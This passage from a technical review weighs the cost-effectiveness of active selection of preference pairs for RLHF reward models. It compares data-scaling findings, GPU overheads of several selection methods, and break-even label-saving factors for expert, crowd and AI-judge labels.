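Asghari and colleagues contrast their results with those of Hou and colleagues, whom they cite as evidence that standard RLHF improves very little with much more preference data. But Hou and colleagues found the plateau while training language models on more prompts, which needed no new labels because the responses were scored by a reward model that had already finished learning. Over more than 200,000 prompts, the predicted reward rose steadily, while scores on mathematics and programming tests rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The plateau therefore shows that further training against the same reward model brings little benefit.

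The reward model itself kept improving when Hou and colleagues gave it more mathematics questions and more solutions per question. They used 11,000 questions with up to 40 solutions each, and measured how well the reward model picked the best of several new solutions. For datasets of the same size, more questions were better than more solutions per question, and performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions. This strengthens the case for testing BAL-PM against a baseline that labels one pair from each of many random posts.

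In Hou and colleagues' experiments, a better reward model produced much smaller gains when used for reinforcement learning than when used to pick the best of several responses. Dwaracherla and colleagues, Shen and colleagues, and Zhao and Jun all tested query selection by picking the best of several responses, so their gains could shrink if a developer used the same reward models for reinforcement learning.

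More training data can worsen performance. In one experiment in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, overall performance fell noticeably when the share of newly collected data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%. The paper suggests that good training prompts are scarce. If a random baseline declines in this way, it may never reach the selection method's performance, and the label-saving factor would then partly reflect poor prompts rather than a lack of labels.

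*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varies the number of preference labels from 600 to 300,000. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplies the labels, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learn from them. A formula based on the square root of a logarithm fits the resulting rewards well across model sizes, levels of label noise and optimisation methods. The experiment uses 300 comparisons per prompt, so its largest dataset covers only 1,000 prompts. Asghari and colleagues label each prompt once, so these results can't confirm or refute their offline curve. A billion labels is also more than 3,000 times the size of the largest dataset.

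### What selection costs in computing

Oh and colleagues report the most striking overhead. On an H200 GPU, each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took about 20 times as long with selection as with random choice (181 seconds versus 9). The added cost per label is small. The extra 172 seconds cover a batch of 64 pairs, or 2.7 seconds per pair, which comes to about $0.002 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour.

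The delay may matter more than the money. One annotator who spends a minute on each pair needs about an hour for a batch of 64, so a three-minute wait between batches is unimportant. But 64 annotators working in parallel finish the batch in a minute and then wait three minutes for the next one.

In Melikidze and colleagues' pipeline, the main expense is generating 30 responses to every prompt. They estimate 600 GPU-hours for generation on about 60,000 prompts, 32 for the selection loop, and 600 for judging all the responses. They judged every response in advance so that they could compare many selection rules, but in normal use the judge would rate only the two selected responses. Random choice needs only two responses in the first place. Scaling the estimates accordingly gives these costs:

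| GPU-hours for 60,000 pairs | Random choice | DRTS or DeltaUCB |
|---|---|---|
| Generating responses | 40 | 600 |
| Selecting pairs | 0 | 32 |
| Judging two responses per prompt | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 672 |

A selected pair therefore takes 8.4 times as much GPU time as a random one. The 5,000 to 10,000 selected pairs that outperformed 60,000 random ones in DPO would take 56 to 112 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for the random pairs, so selection could cut the number of AI labels sixfold and still use more computing. Melikidze and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest choosing which language models to ask before generating any responses. DeltaQwen already avoids most of the extra computing because it needs only two responses and no judge.

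Asghari and colleagues' selection method adds much less: under 5% more reward-model parameters, and no more responses than online training with random pairs.

The online system generates more text per label than offline training, but not more in total. It generates 16 responses to each prompt sent for labelling and another 16 to a prompt used only for training, or 32 per label. Offline training generates about four per label, two for the annotator and two when training the language model. At the measured tenfold gain, 20,000 online labels match 200,000 offline labels and require 640,000 responses instead of about 800,000.

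Periodic training has a different drawback, because it restarts both models from their initial weights after every block of labels. Collecting 200,000 labels takes eight rounds, each of which trains on all the blocks so far. The rounds process 36 blocks in total, compared with eight if each block were used only once. Shorter blocks would improve the results but require more retraining.

### When selection pays for itself

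Let $p$ be the full cost of a random labelled pair, including its two responses, and $c$ the extra computing cost of selecting a pair. Buying $N$ random pairs costs $Np$. With a label-saving factor of $F$, a developer needs only $N/F$ selected pairs, which cost $N(p+c)/F$. Selection is cheaper when

$$F > 1 + \frac{c}{p}$$

The calculation below assumes $10 for an expert label, $0.30 for a crowd label and $0.01 for an AI label, close to the prices that Lambert and *Skywork-Reward-V2* report. The thirtyfold gap between crowd and AI labels also matches a 2023 study by Gilardi and colleagues, cited in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), in which ChatGPT labelled several kinds of text more accurately than crowd workers at about one-thirtieth of the cost. For computing, the calculation uses two costs, both at $3 per GPU-hour. One is $0.002 per pair, based on Oh and colleagues' timings,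 and the other is $0.03, based on the cost of generating 30 responses.

| Label | Price | Break-even factor at $0.002 | Break-even factor at $0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | $10 | 1.0002 | 1.003 |
| Crowd | $0.30 | 1.007 | 1.1 |
| AI | $0.01 | 1.2 | 4 |

When experts do the labelling, almost any real reduction in the number of labels saves enough money to cover the computing cost. AI labels cost less, so a method that generates 30 responses per prompt has to cut the number of labels to a quarter to break even.

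These break-even factors leave out the fixed cost of building and testing a selection system. The next table shows what selection would save on a project that would otherwise buy 100,000 labels for randomly chosen queries, assuming the lower computing cost. BAL-PM achieved a factor of 1.5 with human labels on Reddit summaries, and a factor of 4 is a more optimistic assumption.

| Label | Cost of 100,000 random labels | Saving at a factor of 1.5 | Saving at a factor of 4 |
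|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | $1,000,000 | $333,000 | $750,000 |
| Crowd | $30,000 | $9,900 | $22,000 |
| AI | $1,000 | $200 | $700 |

If building the system takes $50,000 of engineers' time, only the project with expert labels recovers the cost. A company that reuses the system for many projects could also save money with crowd labels. Any labels used for tuning reduce the saving further, and 5,000 expert labels would cost another $50,000.

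Replacing crowd workers with an AI judge would cut the bill from $30,000 to $1,000, as much as selection would save if it reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of 30. This assumes that AI labels are as useful as crowd labels, which depends on the task. Gilardi and colleagues did not study preferences between responses, and an AI judge may have biases that the trained model then learns. Selection is therefore most attractive where AI judges are unreliable and few people are qualified to label, as in some areas of medicine or law. If an expert needs five minutes per pair, 100,000 labels take more than 8,300 hours, and reducing the number of labels by a factor of 1.5 saves almost 2,800 of them.

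Selected pairs may also cost more to label. Many selection methods favour close or unfamiliar comparisons, which probably take longer to judge. If annotators earn an hourly wage and selected pairs take 50% longer, reducing the number of labels by a factor of 1.5 saves no money. The main selection studies used recorded human labels, simulators or AI judges, so they did not measure this effect.

With expert labels, a selection method that does worse than random choice is a much greater financial risk than the computing cost. At a label-saving factor of 0.8, matching 100,000 randomly selected labels would take 125,000 labels chosen by the method and cost an extra $250,000.
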